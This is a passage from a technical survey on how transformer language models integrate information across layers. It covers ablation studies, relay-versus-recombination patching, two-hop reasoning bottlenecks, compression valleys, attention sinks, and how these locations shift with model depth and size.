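| Pythia-1.4B | 0.02 | 1.23 | 224× | 19.8× |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.02 | 0.81 | 111× | 5.3× |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1,253× | 898× |
| OLMo-1B | 0.07 | 1.08 | 19.8× | 7.8× |
| Amber-7B | 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.8× | 1.2× |

Deleting the component did more damage than the random deletion in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the margin varied widely. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random deletion. In Amber-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.8 and 1.05.

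This makes it hard to dismiss the connected component as an algebraic leftover. But a random vector is a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it mostly misses the directions the model uses. A stricter control would remove a part of the same layer's write that is as long as the connected component but that smaller groups of layers can account for. Subtracting the component can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, particularly when the component is longer than the write it came from.

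In Pythia-410M, layers 5–8 score highest of all blocks of four layers. They lie within the early band of strong components, and removing them raises perplexity from 34.7 to nearly 16,000. Removing layers 18–21, the lowest-scoring block, raises it only to 156. In six of the seven models, the highest-scoring block of four is in roughly the first third of the network.

The pattern has two exceptions. Amber-7B's strongest block of four is at layers 27–30 of 32. For pairs of layers, the peak is near the end of the network in five of the seven models, including Pythia-410M. So the location of joint computation depends on how many layers have to take part, even within one model and using one method.

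Kim and Lim measured only groups of adjacent layers. A 24-layer model has 19 blocks of six neighbouring layers but 134,596 possible groups of six, and each group takes 64 partial runs to analyse. If layer 8 writes "spider" and layer 20 turns it into "eight", no block of six contains both. Csordás and colleagues found distant pairs of layers that affect each other in Llama and Qwen models by removing one layer's contribution directly from the input of each later layer. The early band is therefore where *neighbouring* layers depend on one another most, but a model may complete a two-hop inference elsewhere.

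### Passing an answer on or working it out

The connected component can also make a layer that only passes on a finished answer look as if it takes part in joint computation. If the second layer in the numerical case adds $h$ instead of $h^2$, the component is $4-2-2+1=1$, even though that layer only copies what is in the stream, including the first layer's result.

Ablation can show that a network needs a component without showing what the component does. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates this with a network of communicating modules. One module, the source, stores who holds each object, and another, the receiver, stores where each person is. The network answers "Where is the football?" correctly, but fails when the researchers cut the channel between the two. The source may have sent the holder's name, which the receiver used to look up the location in its own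 memory. He and Wu call this *recombination*. Or the source may have computed the location by some other route and sent the finished answer for the receiver to repeat, which they call *relay*. Cutting the channel breaks both, so the failure doesn't show which one the network used.

The test takes a message from the model's run on a second input and inserts it into the run on the first. The facts in the inputs are chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer.

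| | Who holds the football | Where the relevant people are |
|---|---|---|
| Input that receives the message | Jeff | Jeff is in the room, Bill is in the hospital |
| Input that supplies the message | Bill | Bill is in the kitchen |

If the inserted message has no effect on the receiver, the answer stays "room". If the receiver relays the other input's answer, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiver looks Bill up in its own memory, the answer becomes "hospital". Ordinary patching often can't distinguish the last two cases, relay and recombination, because the two inputs usually differ in only one fact and both cases then predict the same word.

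He and Wu ran the test on a purpose-built language model with 6.9 million parameters. Its four recurrent modules can exchange information only through a shared message, so no other route between them could explain the result. Across four trained versions, the model gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases with the inserted message, compared with 0.4% without it. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up in its memory. Restoring that module's original memory queries while leaving the message in place brought back the original answer in all but one case.

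Two other models, which had the same architecture and differed only in training data, show why the three-answer test is needed. For one model, the researchers scrambled the receiver's records during training, so only the source could work out the answer. Both models were almost perfectly accurate and failed without the channel, and ordinary patching gave the same result in both. In the three-answer test, the model trained on scrambled records produced the relayed answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other produced the recombined answer in all 512.

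Ablation can also understate how much a model uses a route. He and Wu gave two models a second path between modules and trained them to work without the first. Zeroing the first path reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But inserting a message through it changed the output to the recombined answer in 76 and 134 cases, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise. These results measure the effect illustrated by the two interchangeable "spider" layers, and they show that a layer may still do something even if deleting it is harmless.

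Some earlier interventions resemble the three-answer test. In Claude's arithmetic, inserting 63 in place of 42 led to the answer 70, which later layers couldn't have reached by relaying the inserted value. The swap from "spider" to "ant" can't rule out relay on its own, but the earlier effect of bridge swaps makes relay unlikely.

He and Wu tried their method on one pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of an object, then saw a table matching names to locker codes and had to give the owner's code. Inserting the activation for a different name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, so the test worked in just over half the cases. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, restoring the attention pattern at the answer position reversed the change, and inserting that pattern alone reproduced it.

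That attention was in the last eight of the model's 28 layers. Altering it in eight early layers had no effect. The model therefore looked up a fact elsewhere in the prompt late in its layers, much as Llemma-7B seemed to fetch digits near the top. But the model had already written out the owner's name, at a position the researchers knew in advance. To run the test on an unwritten concept such as "spider", researchers would first have to find the layer and position that carry it. They would also need a second prompt that separates its relayed answer from its recombined one.

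## Bottlenecks in shallow and deep models

A model that computes an intermediate result in its late layers has few layers left in which to use it. Adding layers helps only if the added layers can do the next step.

### When the first hop finishes too late

In 2024, Biran and colleagues tested whether this serial bottleneck explains why models fail two-hop questions even when they can recall both facts. They collected questions that a model got wrong although it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. They ran each question once and recorded the vector at one position after some layer. Then they ran the question again, inserted that vector into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This *back-patching* lets the model apply its earlier layers again, this time to the later result.

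| Model | Layers | Failures fixed by patching the end of the first hop | Failures fixed by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

A question counted as fixed if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, so these figures show what a perfect choice of layers could achieve. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so the deeper model had more chances to succeed by luck. We therefore can't conclude from the table that late resolution is a bigger problem in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B.

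The evidence that the first hop finishes late when models fail is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Llama 3 70B showed a smaller delay, from layer 27.1 to 29.2. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed. Even when the bridge entity becomes readable late, a model may still answer correctly if, as Liu and colleagues propose, shallow layers recall facts related to the answer before then.

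The spider question shows how identifying the animal in a late layer could matter in models of different depths. Suppose a model needs more layers to identify the spider from "the animal that Arachne became" than from "the animal that spins webs".

| Model and description | "Spider" is ready after layer | Layers that can turn "spider" into "eight" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, easy description | 5 | 6–9 | Correct |
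| 12 layers, hard description | 10 | 6–9 | Wrong, with 2 layers left |
| 48 layers, hard description, every step stretched | 40 | 21–36 | Wrong, with 8 layers left |
| 48 layers, hard description, first hop still takes 10 layers | 10 | 21–36 | Correct |

Back-patching could let the 12-layer model answer correctly by moving "spider" from layer 10 back to layer 5. The stretched 48-layer model would also answer correctly if it had a second copy of the leg fact above layer 40. Without that copy, the eight layers after layer 40 are no more useful than the two after layer 10 in the smaller model.

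### Upper layers that never learned the second step

Back-patching gives a model both more computation and access to facts in its lower layers, so it can't show which of the two the model lacked. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates these explanations by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

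After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even when the first didn't. It almost always failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own. The bridge entity was present by layer 5 and the model had learned the second fact, so the failure arose in the upper layers.

When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can look up the answer and its upper layers only have to pass it on. The experiments support this explanation. A linear map could predict the final vector from the vector at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but it did much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. They had learned to do that only for facts that appeared as second hops in training.

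The researchers then gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four. The input still passed through eight layers, so this *looped* model had no extra depth, but its upper layers could now do what its lower layers had learned to do. Looped GPT-style models scored 97% when only the second fact was one of the 2,000, and 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the scores were 79% and 66%. Looping also made the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 more similar to the vector the same entity had at layer 1 when it appeared as an input. The cosine similarity was near zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model, so the weights shared with the lower layers could recognize the entity.

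Changing the training data can also fix the failure. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples in which an entity maps to itself. These teach the model that an entity it has just produced is the same as that entity in a prompt, and they restore two-hop reasoning without new layers. *Back Attention* (2025) instead lets lower layers read vectors from higher ones. With this addition, a one-layer transformer matched the accuracy of a two-layer one, and four pretrained models improved on five datasets.

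Training also limits how many hops a shallow model can do. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on questions about artificial people, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model scored 6.3% on four-hop questions when trained on 50 times as many questions as the two-hop task used, and 100% when trained on 100 times as many. The low score could easily be mistaken for evidence that 12 layers are too few. Introducing shorter chains first reduced the requirement to five times the two-hop amount.

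Depth still matters. In the successful four-hop model, changing the first bridge entity had its strongest effect at layer 1, changing the second had its effect mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect at higher layers. Yao and colleagues report that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also describes tasks that fail below some minimum depth. The theorem Yao and colleagues offer as an explanation is much too weak to account for this in practice, because it requires only one more layer for every 1.2 million hops in a model of GPT-2's width with 16-bit numbers.

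Deep pretrained models still fail some multi-hop questions, even with more layers than they need. In Llama 3 70B, more than 50 layers remain after the average bridge entity becomes readable. Counts from Liu and colleagues imply that Llama 3 8B failed 41% of two-hop questions and 59% of four-hop questions even when it had learned every fact in the chain. It is unclear whether depth alone makes failures rarer, because Llama 3 70B is also much wider than Llama 3 8B, and Biran and colleagues sampled a fixed number of failures for each type of entity, so their samples don't give failure rates.

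### One giant vector and the compression valley

To look for a geometric bottleneck, researchers put the vectors for all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix, one per row. The matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. *Matrix-based entropy* is high when the vectors use many directions about equally and low when one direction dominates:

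$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally used directions that would give the same entropy. It is one version of the *effective rank*.

Suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each $p_j$ is 1/4, so the effective rank is 4. If the first vector becomes 30 times as long, its squared length is 900, compared with 1 for each of the others, so $p_1 = 900/903$ and the effective rank drops to 1.03. The other three vectors haven't changed, and their effective rank without the first token is still 3.

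Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in real models. In *Layer by Layer*, they report that entropy in Pythia models falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output, a pattern they call a *compression valley*. BERT, which reads text in both directions, shows little compression, and Mamba, which does not use attention, shows only mild compression. Of five image models, only AIM had a valley. AIM predicts image patches in order, much as a language model predicts tokens, and Skean and colleagues conclude that training on this kind of prediction causes the valley.

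Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the valley to the first token's enormous vector, whose length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at a certain layer. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the total squared length of the other vectors, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first vector's direction. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. Choosing the first vector's direction already gives $M+\alpha R$, so

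$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

In the four-token example, $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is exactly 900/903. In the compressed layers of Pythia-410M, the entropy limit implied by this bound is almost equal to the measured entropy, so the giant vector accounts for nearly all of the compression there.

The giant vector also occurs alongside *attention sinks*, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. When a head has little to contribute, it can put most of its weight on the first token and extract almost nothing from it. To test whether the giant vector causes both the compression and the sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared.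 In some other models, however, the sinks remained after the compression disappeared. Compression is therefore better described as a side effect of the giant vector than of the sinks.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

Based on these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed that models process information in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads broadly and mixes information from many tokens. From about 20% to 85%, the giant vector is present, entropy is low and broad mixing stops. In the last 15%, the other vectors approach the giant one in length, entropy recovers, and many heads attend to particular positions, such as the current token or the one before it.

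The boundaries are approximate. In some models, broad mixing lasts for only one layer, and the other vectors start to grow at 40–60% of depth. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that entropy peaks around layer 27 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (about 84% of depth) and at layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (about 78%). Much of the recovery therefore comes before the last phase begins.

Some information still moves between tokens in the compressed phase. Biran and colleagues found that the transfer to the last token first appeared, on average, at layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of the attention sinks in the middle layers depends on the prompt, whereas the amount of early mixing hardly does. A head that is idle on one prompt may therefore move information about the bridge entity on another.

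A stricter test is to train models without some of their attention layers and see how well they perform. *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) trained models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters with no attention in the top layers, keeping about two-thirds of the attention layers and adding some MLPs to make up for the removed parameters. The largest model had a slightly lower perplexity than the standard design (10.54 compared with 10.67), while the 350-million-parameter model had a slightly higher one (12.60 compared with 12.49). In the two smallest sizes, performance fell substantially when fewer than about half the attention layers remained.

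For ordinary text, a model can do without mixing information between tokens in the upper third of its layers if it is trained that way from the start. This is compatible with evidence that some pretrained models look up facts in late layers. Those models were trained with attention at every layer, and the tests here measured perplexity and performance on common-sense questions, which may need few such lookups.

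### Does the valley deepen in larger models?

Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found a more pronounced valley in the larger ones. They interpret this as a greater ability to distil relevant features. The comparison is by size, though, and larger Pythia models aren't always deeper. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, while Pythia-410M has 24.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, using a single maths problem as the prompt. The valley, the sinks and the giant vector appear there too, but the researchers report no trend in the valley's depth or location. The valley deepened with size among small Pythia models, but we don't know whether it keeps deepening, or moves, as a model gains layers, because none of these comparisons varies the number of layers alone.

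A deeper valley might also mean only that the first token's vector has grown. In the example with four tokens, making that vector 100 times as long instead of 30 would lower the entropy further without changing the other tokens. A fair comparison between shallow and deep models would recompute the entropy after removing the first token's vector and any other giant vectors.

### Compressed but not more meaningful

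If a model integrates a sentence's meaning in the valley, the vectors there should represent meaning especially well. Skean and colleagues found some support for this. On 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts, the best layer was often near the middle and beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the tests on larger models and found the best results at 25–75% of depth.

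Rizwan, Haider and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They tested whether a model places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For example, "the spider ate the fly" should be closer to "the arachnid consumed the insect" than to "the fly ate the spider". Models often placed the sentence closer to the one with similar words. Averaged token vectors typically did worse on this test over a stretch of middle layers, then recovered in later layers.

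Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the input token from its vector, and these too did worst around the middle layers. At 40–60% of depth, where entropy was lowest or just starting to rise, the models had lost much of the surface wording but did not yet represent the meaning well. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped in the same region, but performance on clustering and reranking did not. Scores were usually highest in the last few layers.

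Both groups used tasks from the same benchmark, so the tasks alone don't explain the conflict. But they tested different models, and Rizwan and colleagues included two trained specifically to produce sentence embeddings. A result from biology also suggests that the best layer may lie outside the valley. In Evo, a model trained on DNA, compression begins at layer 11, and *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends taking embeddings from layer 10.

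KaLM, one of the embedding models, helps to separate entropy from meaning. It is based on Gemma 3 but uses a different form of attention, and its entropy stays roughly constant across layers. Rizwan and colleagues still found a similar dip in the middle layers, so low entropy can't be the whole cause.

Training for reasoning doesn't seem to require more compression either. Skean and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on maths and worked solutions, had higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. They suggest that it keeps more of the context, which is plausible for multi-step problems. The result would be surprising if low entropy were a direct sign of integration.

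Compression could still help integration indirectly. The giant vector gives heads a way to do nothing, which may stop tokens from blending together while MLPs process what earlier layers have gathered. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. But their ablations measured entropy, attention and vector length, so we can't tell from them whether later layers lost information they use. The valley is a real feature of the geometry, but we don't yet know whether it is a bottleneck.

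### How many concepts fit at once

J-space's small share of the variance in Claude's activations doesn't prove that it is a capacity bottleneck. Variance depends on how large the activations are along a direction, not on how much information later layers can get from them. In the geometric example, the first of the four tokens had 99.7% of the squared length and could have been the same in every prompt, while the other 0.3% contained everything that distinguished the remaining tokens. A J-space component with 5% of the variance could likewise hold all the concepts that a later layer uses.

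The limited number of concepts in J-space is better evidence of a bottleneck, as is the finding that an arithmetic result and another concept appear to compete for space. But the lens can miss concepts that a model is using, so the layer may hold more concepts than the lens can read. To establish a bottleneck, researchers would have to show that answers get worse when a question requires more concepts at once.

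Very shallow models can run short of capacity because they have too few steps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that answers questions with $k$ hops and $R$ possible relations. The model has no later layer for the next lookup, so one construction needs embeddings whose width grows with $R^k$, apparently because each entity's vector must have room for the answer to every possible chain. Ten relations give 100 possible chains for two hops and 1,000 for three. A very wide MLP is an alternative to wide embeddings, and writing out the steps removes the exponential growth. This limit applies to stored answers, so it differs from the J-space limit on how many concepts are active at one moment.

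No study has directly compared how many active concepts shallow and deep models can use. One could train models of the same width but different depths on the same data, then ask them how many legs several animals have in total, identifying each animal only by a description. A shallow model might have to represent all the animals at once, while a deep one could work through them in turn and keep only a running total. If the deep model could handle more animals before its accuracy fell, its extra layers would be making up for a limit on how many concepts it can represent at once.

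## How the location changes with model depth and size

The best way to find out whether integration takes a fixed number of layers or takes more layers in deeper models would be to compare models that differ only in their number of layers. Released model families rarely allow this, because larger models usually have both more layers and a wider residual stream.

### Two models with the same 28 layers

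The number of parameters in a transformer's layers is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so a model can grow without getting deeper. Larger models in a family usually have more layers, but the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models both have 28, so depth can't explain any difference between them.

Hu and colleagues measured effective depth in four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives two of their measures for the instruction-tuned models on common-sense sentence completion: the switch from erasing features to strengthening them, and the logit lens's overlap with the final words.

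| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Switch from erasing to strengthening | Overlap with the final words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 12 | Layer 16 (61%) | Layer 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 28 | Layer 17 (64%) | Layer 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 40 | Layer 27 (58%) | Layer 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 40 | Layer 43 (69%) | Layer 61 (97%) |

The switch comes at nearly the same layer in the two 28-layer models, but much later in the deeper ones. If it happened after a fixed number of layers, it would be near layer 16 in all four. On grade-school maths, the same models switch at layers 20, 20, 32 and 46, which is 69–75% of depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the switch happens at about the point where layers stop affecting later tokens. The end of the integrating phase therefore seems to scale with depth, at least in this family, but the switch doesn't show where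 integration begins.

The location identified by the overlap measure moves three layers between the 1.5B and 7B models, then stays at 96–97% of depth. Nearly all of the shift occurs between these two models, which have the same number of layers. Comparing only the smallest and largest models could therefore wrongly suggest that the 36 extra layers caused it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, offer another way to separate parameter count from depth. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applied the overlap measure to questions about tables. Most models reached the threshold at 75–90% of their depth, and the three mixture-of-experts models reached it at a similar relative depth to ordinary models of comparable capacity. But this measure tracks when the output settles, which can happen long after a model has combined the facts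 it needs.

### Matching the layers of a shallow and a deep model

Csordás and colleagues tested stretching more directly by trying to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. They trained a separate linear map $f_{lm}$ from each layer $m$ of the small model to each layer $l$ of the large one, 1,344 maps in all, and measured the relative error

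$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5\text{B}})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}}\rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues used the layers of a 28-layer model to predict those of a 48-layer model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so they concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. In that case, layer 9 of the smaller model should best predict layer 15 of the larger one, because $9 \times 48/28 \approx 15.4$. If early steps took a fixed number of layers, it should best predict layer 9.

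Some of this diagonal is expected because both models start from embeddings of the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so their first layers should match, as should their last layers. The middle layers are more informative, but they can't rule out a mixture of the two rules. For example, if the first three layers kept a fixed position and only the rest stretched, layer 9 would match layer 14 instead of 15. A linear map also compares everything in the residual stream, including what earlier layers added, so a good match doesn't show that the two layers perform the same computation.

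### Smaller steps in deeper models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between a token's residual stream vector before and after each layer in Pythia models of several depths. The first and last layers turn the vector by nearly a right angle, whatever the model's depth. The middle layers turn it much less, by about 26 degrees in Pythia-410M, and their average turn is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model.

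This fits a mixed rule, in which a few layers at each end do a fixed job and deeper models spread the work in between over more layers. It fits less well with the idea that a deep model repeats a shallow model's layers one for one and then adds new stages after them, because the early layers should then make steps of the same size in both models.

However, an angle measures how much a vector changes, not what the change does. A model could combine the facts it needs in a few middle layers and use the others for small corrections. The Pythia models also differ in width, so depth may not be the only reason for the smaller steps.

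The study also asks why extra layers help at all. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the benchmark scores of 132 base models even after they controlled for other aspects of size. Liu and colleagues split a model's loss, its average prediction error, into parts that depend on width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}.$$

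A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models gave a depth exponent $b$ of $1.2 \pm 0.3$. We'd expect an exponent of 1 if many layers made independent attempts at the same job. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of size $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{\ell} \times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, which gives a term proportional to $1/\ell$. In toy networks that instead learned to follow a smooth path in small steps, the exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged.

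If most middle layers only average out one another's errors, a deeper model gains accuracy without gaining many serial steps. This would explain why extra depth does not always relieve a serial bottleneck. But an average across layers could hide a smaller group that does build on one another. In Pythia-410M, one of the models in this study, Kim and Lim found strong joint computation in an early band of layers.

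Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form functional groups that grow in proportion to depth. In Pythia-12B, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location, then restored one activation at a time. An early group of layers seemed to combine the words of the name and recall related facts, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle". If both groups grew with depth, integration would span more layers in deeper models but still take two steps. But the experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show that the groups grow.

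### When "Paris" becomes readable

*JLence*, one person's code repository, has the only comparison here of the J-lens across several small language models. Its author rebuilt the lens from the published description and gave four models a prompt asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. The table shows when each lens found "Paris" (rank 0 is the top word).

| Model | Layers | J-lens rank of "Paris" | Relative depth | Logit lens finds it at about |
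|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 25–46% | Layer 22 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 29–36% | Layer 22 (79%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | About 89 in layers 7–8 | 27–31% | Layer 18 (69%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0 by layer 25 | 60% | Layer 31 (74%) |

The last row uses a stricter threshold than the first three, which makes the answer seem to form much later in the deepest model. In the last row "Paris" is the top word, while in the others it is among the top 100. According to the repository, the J-lens put "Paris" in the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers before the logit lens did. Only the 42-layer model is deep enough for a 26-layer lead, so "Paris" must enter its top 100 at around layer 5, or 12% of depth. For the same lens, prompt and model, the location is therefore 12% or 60% of depth, depending on the threshold.

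The choice of threshold matters even when depth doesn't change. "Paris" enters the top 100 at almost the same layer in the two Qwen models. It enters the top 10 by layer 7 in the 1.5B model, but is still outside the top 10 in layers 8 to 10 of the 7B model. A wider model might represent the answer equally early but also represent more competing words, which would lower the answer's rank. This prompt alone isn't enough to determine whether the answer's location stretches.

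Other studies assume constant relative depth when choosing layers. *JLence* swapped France for China in layers 9–19 of the 28-layer models and 14–29 of the 42-layer one, about a third to two-thirds of the way through each. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth (layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64 and 27 of 40). This is a sensible choice for a practical tool, and a check of all the layers in a model found the best performance in the middle to late layers. But success at a layer chosen this way doesn't show that the best layer stays at the same relative depth across models.

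The small models also reproduced some properties of Claude's workspace band but not others. Swapping the country changed answers about its capital, language, continent and currency together. But when the author swapped Spanish for French, the models continued the passage in French, whereas Claude had kept writing Spanish. Removing J-space directions from Gemma-2-9B reduced multi-step reasoning by 36%, hardly more than the 32% from removing random directions. The author attributes these failures to the models' size. The method could also be responsible, since it removed a fixed set of 40 directions instead of selecting the active ones in each prompt. A second method that did select them, tested on the Qwen models, also failed to affect reasoning specifically. A band at the same relative depth may therefore play a different role in a small model.

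### Similar functions, different layouts

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extends the lens to nine vision-language models, three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. In all nine, the model's eventual answer became readable mainly within an estimated workspace. The question also affected which objects were readable there. For example, when Qwen3-VL-8B was shown a picture with a dog in front and a cat in the distance, either "dog" or "cat" was more readable in its workspace, depending on which region the question mentioned.

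The geometry varied much more. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the lens's word directions began to spread over more dimensions near the start of the workspace. In the 4B and 27B Gemma models, this happened mainly near the output, and in the 12B Gemma model it hardly happened at all. Even models in the same family can therefore perform similar functions without having the same sequence of geometric changes.

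We can't tell from the study whether the workspace stretches, because the researchers set its boundaries by hand. For Gemma, they based the boundaries partly on readability curves that they then described as rising within the workspace. They acknowledge that these curves don't independently confirm the boundaries.

The researchers showed each model a flag and asked for the country's capital. They then replaced the part of the activations that represented the country with the corresponding part from a run on a plain grey image. In all three families, the larger the model, the less often this made a correct answer wrong. Larger models may keep the information in more places, or in directions that the lens doesn't capture. In either case, an intervention that clearly identifies a layer or direction in a small model could have little effect in a large one, even if both models use it.

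### Probe peaks that disagree

Judging whether an answer is correct requires a model to combine it with the question, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly constant location for this judgment. The researchers gave five models questions followed by correct or incorrect answers. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the right one, then averaged the result over 50 questions to get a direction that could score new answers. This direction worked best at 56–70% of depth in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a range that Armstrong and colleagues call a universal optimum.

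But the search covered only seven settings, from 60% to 90% of depth. The 56% figure is the lowest setting, 60%, rounded down to layer 9 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, so the search could not have found an earlier peak in that model. Llama-3.2-1B did best on the validation questions at this setting, but on the test questions it scored 44.7% there and 53.2% at the 75% setting. The paper also lists Qwen2.5-7B as having 32 layers instead of 28. If the researchers used 32 to choose the layer, the model's reported peak at 70% was at about 79%. These results show that correctness is readable past the middle of several models, but not that it is most readable at the same relative depth in all of them.

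Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used a probe at every layer to distinguish prompts that describe a test of an AI system from prompts that describe its ordinary use, and found peaks in the probe's performance at almost every depth.

| Family and sizes | Relative depth of the best layer, in order of size |
|---|---|
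| Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 33%, 96%, 97%, 56%, 2%, 3% |
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 89%, 98%, 30% |
| Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 38%, 43% |

As the Qwen models grow from 1.5B parameters upwards, their peaks move from the end of the network to the very beginning. Depth can't fully explain this, because the peak moves from about layer 27 to about layer 16 between the two 28-layer models. The largest Gemma model also peaks earlier than the smaller ones, but its best score was only 0.586, where 0.5 is chance. With 400 test items, the sampling error on such a score is about 0.03, and picking the best of dozens of layers makes the location even less certain. The two Llama models are too close in size to show a trend.

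A peak at 2% of depth may not reflect integration at all. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, 2% means layer 1. Manek recorded the residual stream before each layer's attention, so if layers are numbered from one, as in the paper, no layer had run and each vector was just a token's embedding. If the code numbers them from zero, one layer had run. Either way, the model could not yet have carried out a chain of steps across layers.

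The probe can still succeed because Manek averaged its scores over a prompt's tokens. If words such as "benchmark" score high and words such as "customer" score low, the averaging combines their information and separates the prompts, even though no token's vector contains information about any other token. An embedding can't encode the distinction as an abstract property of the whole prompt, although Manek suggests that larger models may have such a property available early. The early peaks more likely mean that no later layer separated the prompts better, along the probe's direction, than their wording did.

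### One peak or two

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) used probes on tasks that more clearly require integration. One task was to recognize valid analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". The invalid version only swapped the last two items, giving "a chicken and an egg". Each half makes sense on its own, so a classifier has to use the relationship between the halves to tell the versions apart.

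In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects were most readable in layers 2–7, relations between two objects in layers 8–12, and four-object analogies in layers 10–15. Representations that combine more items were thus most readable in later layers, though the last two ranges overlap.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each peaked twice, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. If the location of relations scaled in proportion to depth, layers 8–12 of the small model would correspond to layers 23–34 of the large one, which matches the second peak. If relations instead took a fixed number of layers, they would stay at layers 8–12, much closer to the first peak. Small differences in accuracy could determine which peak is highest, so a study that reported only that peak could support either rule.

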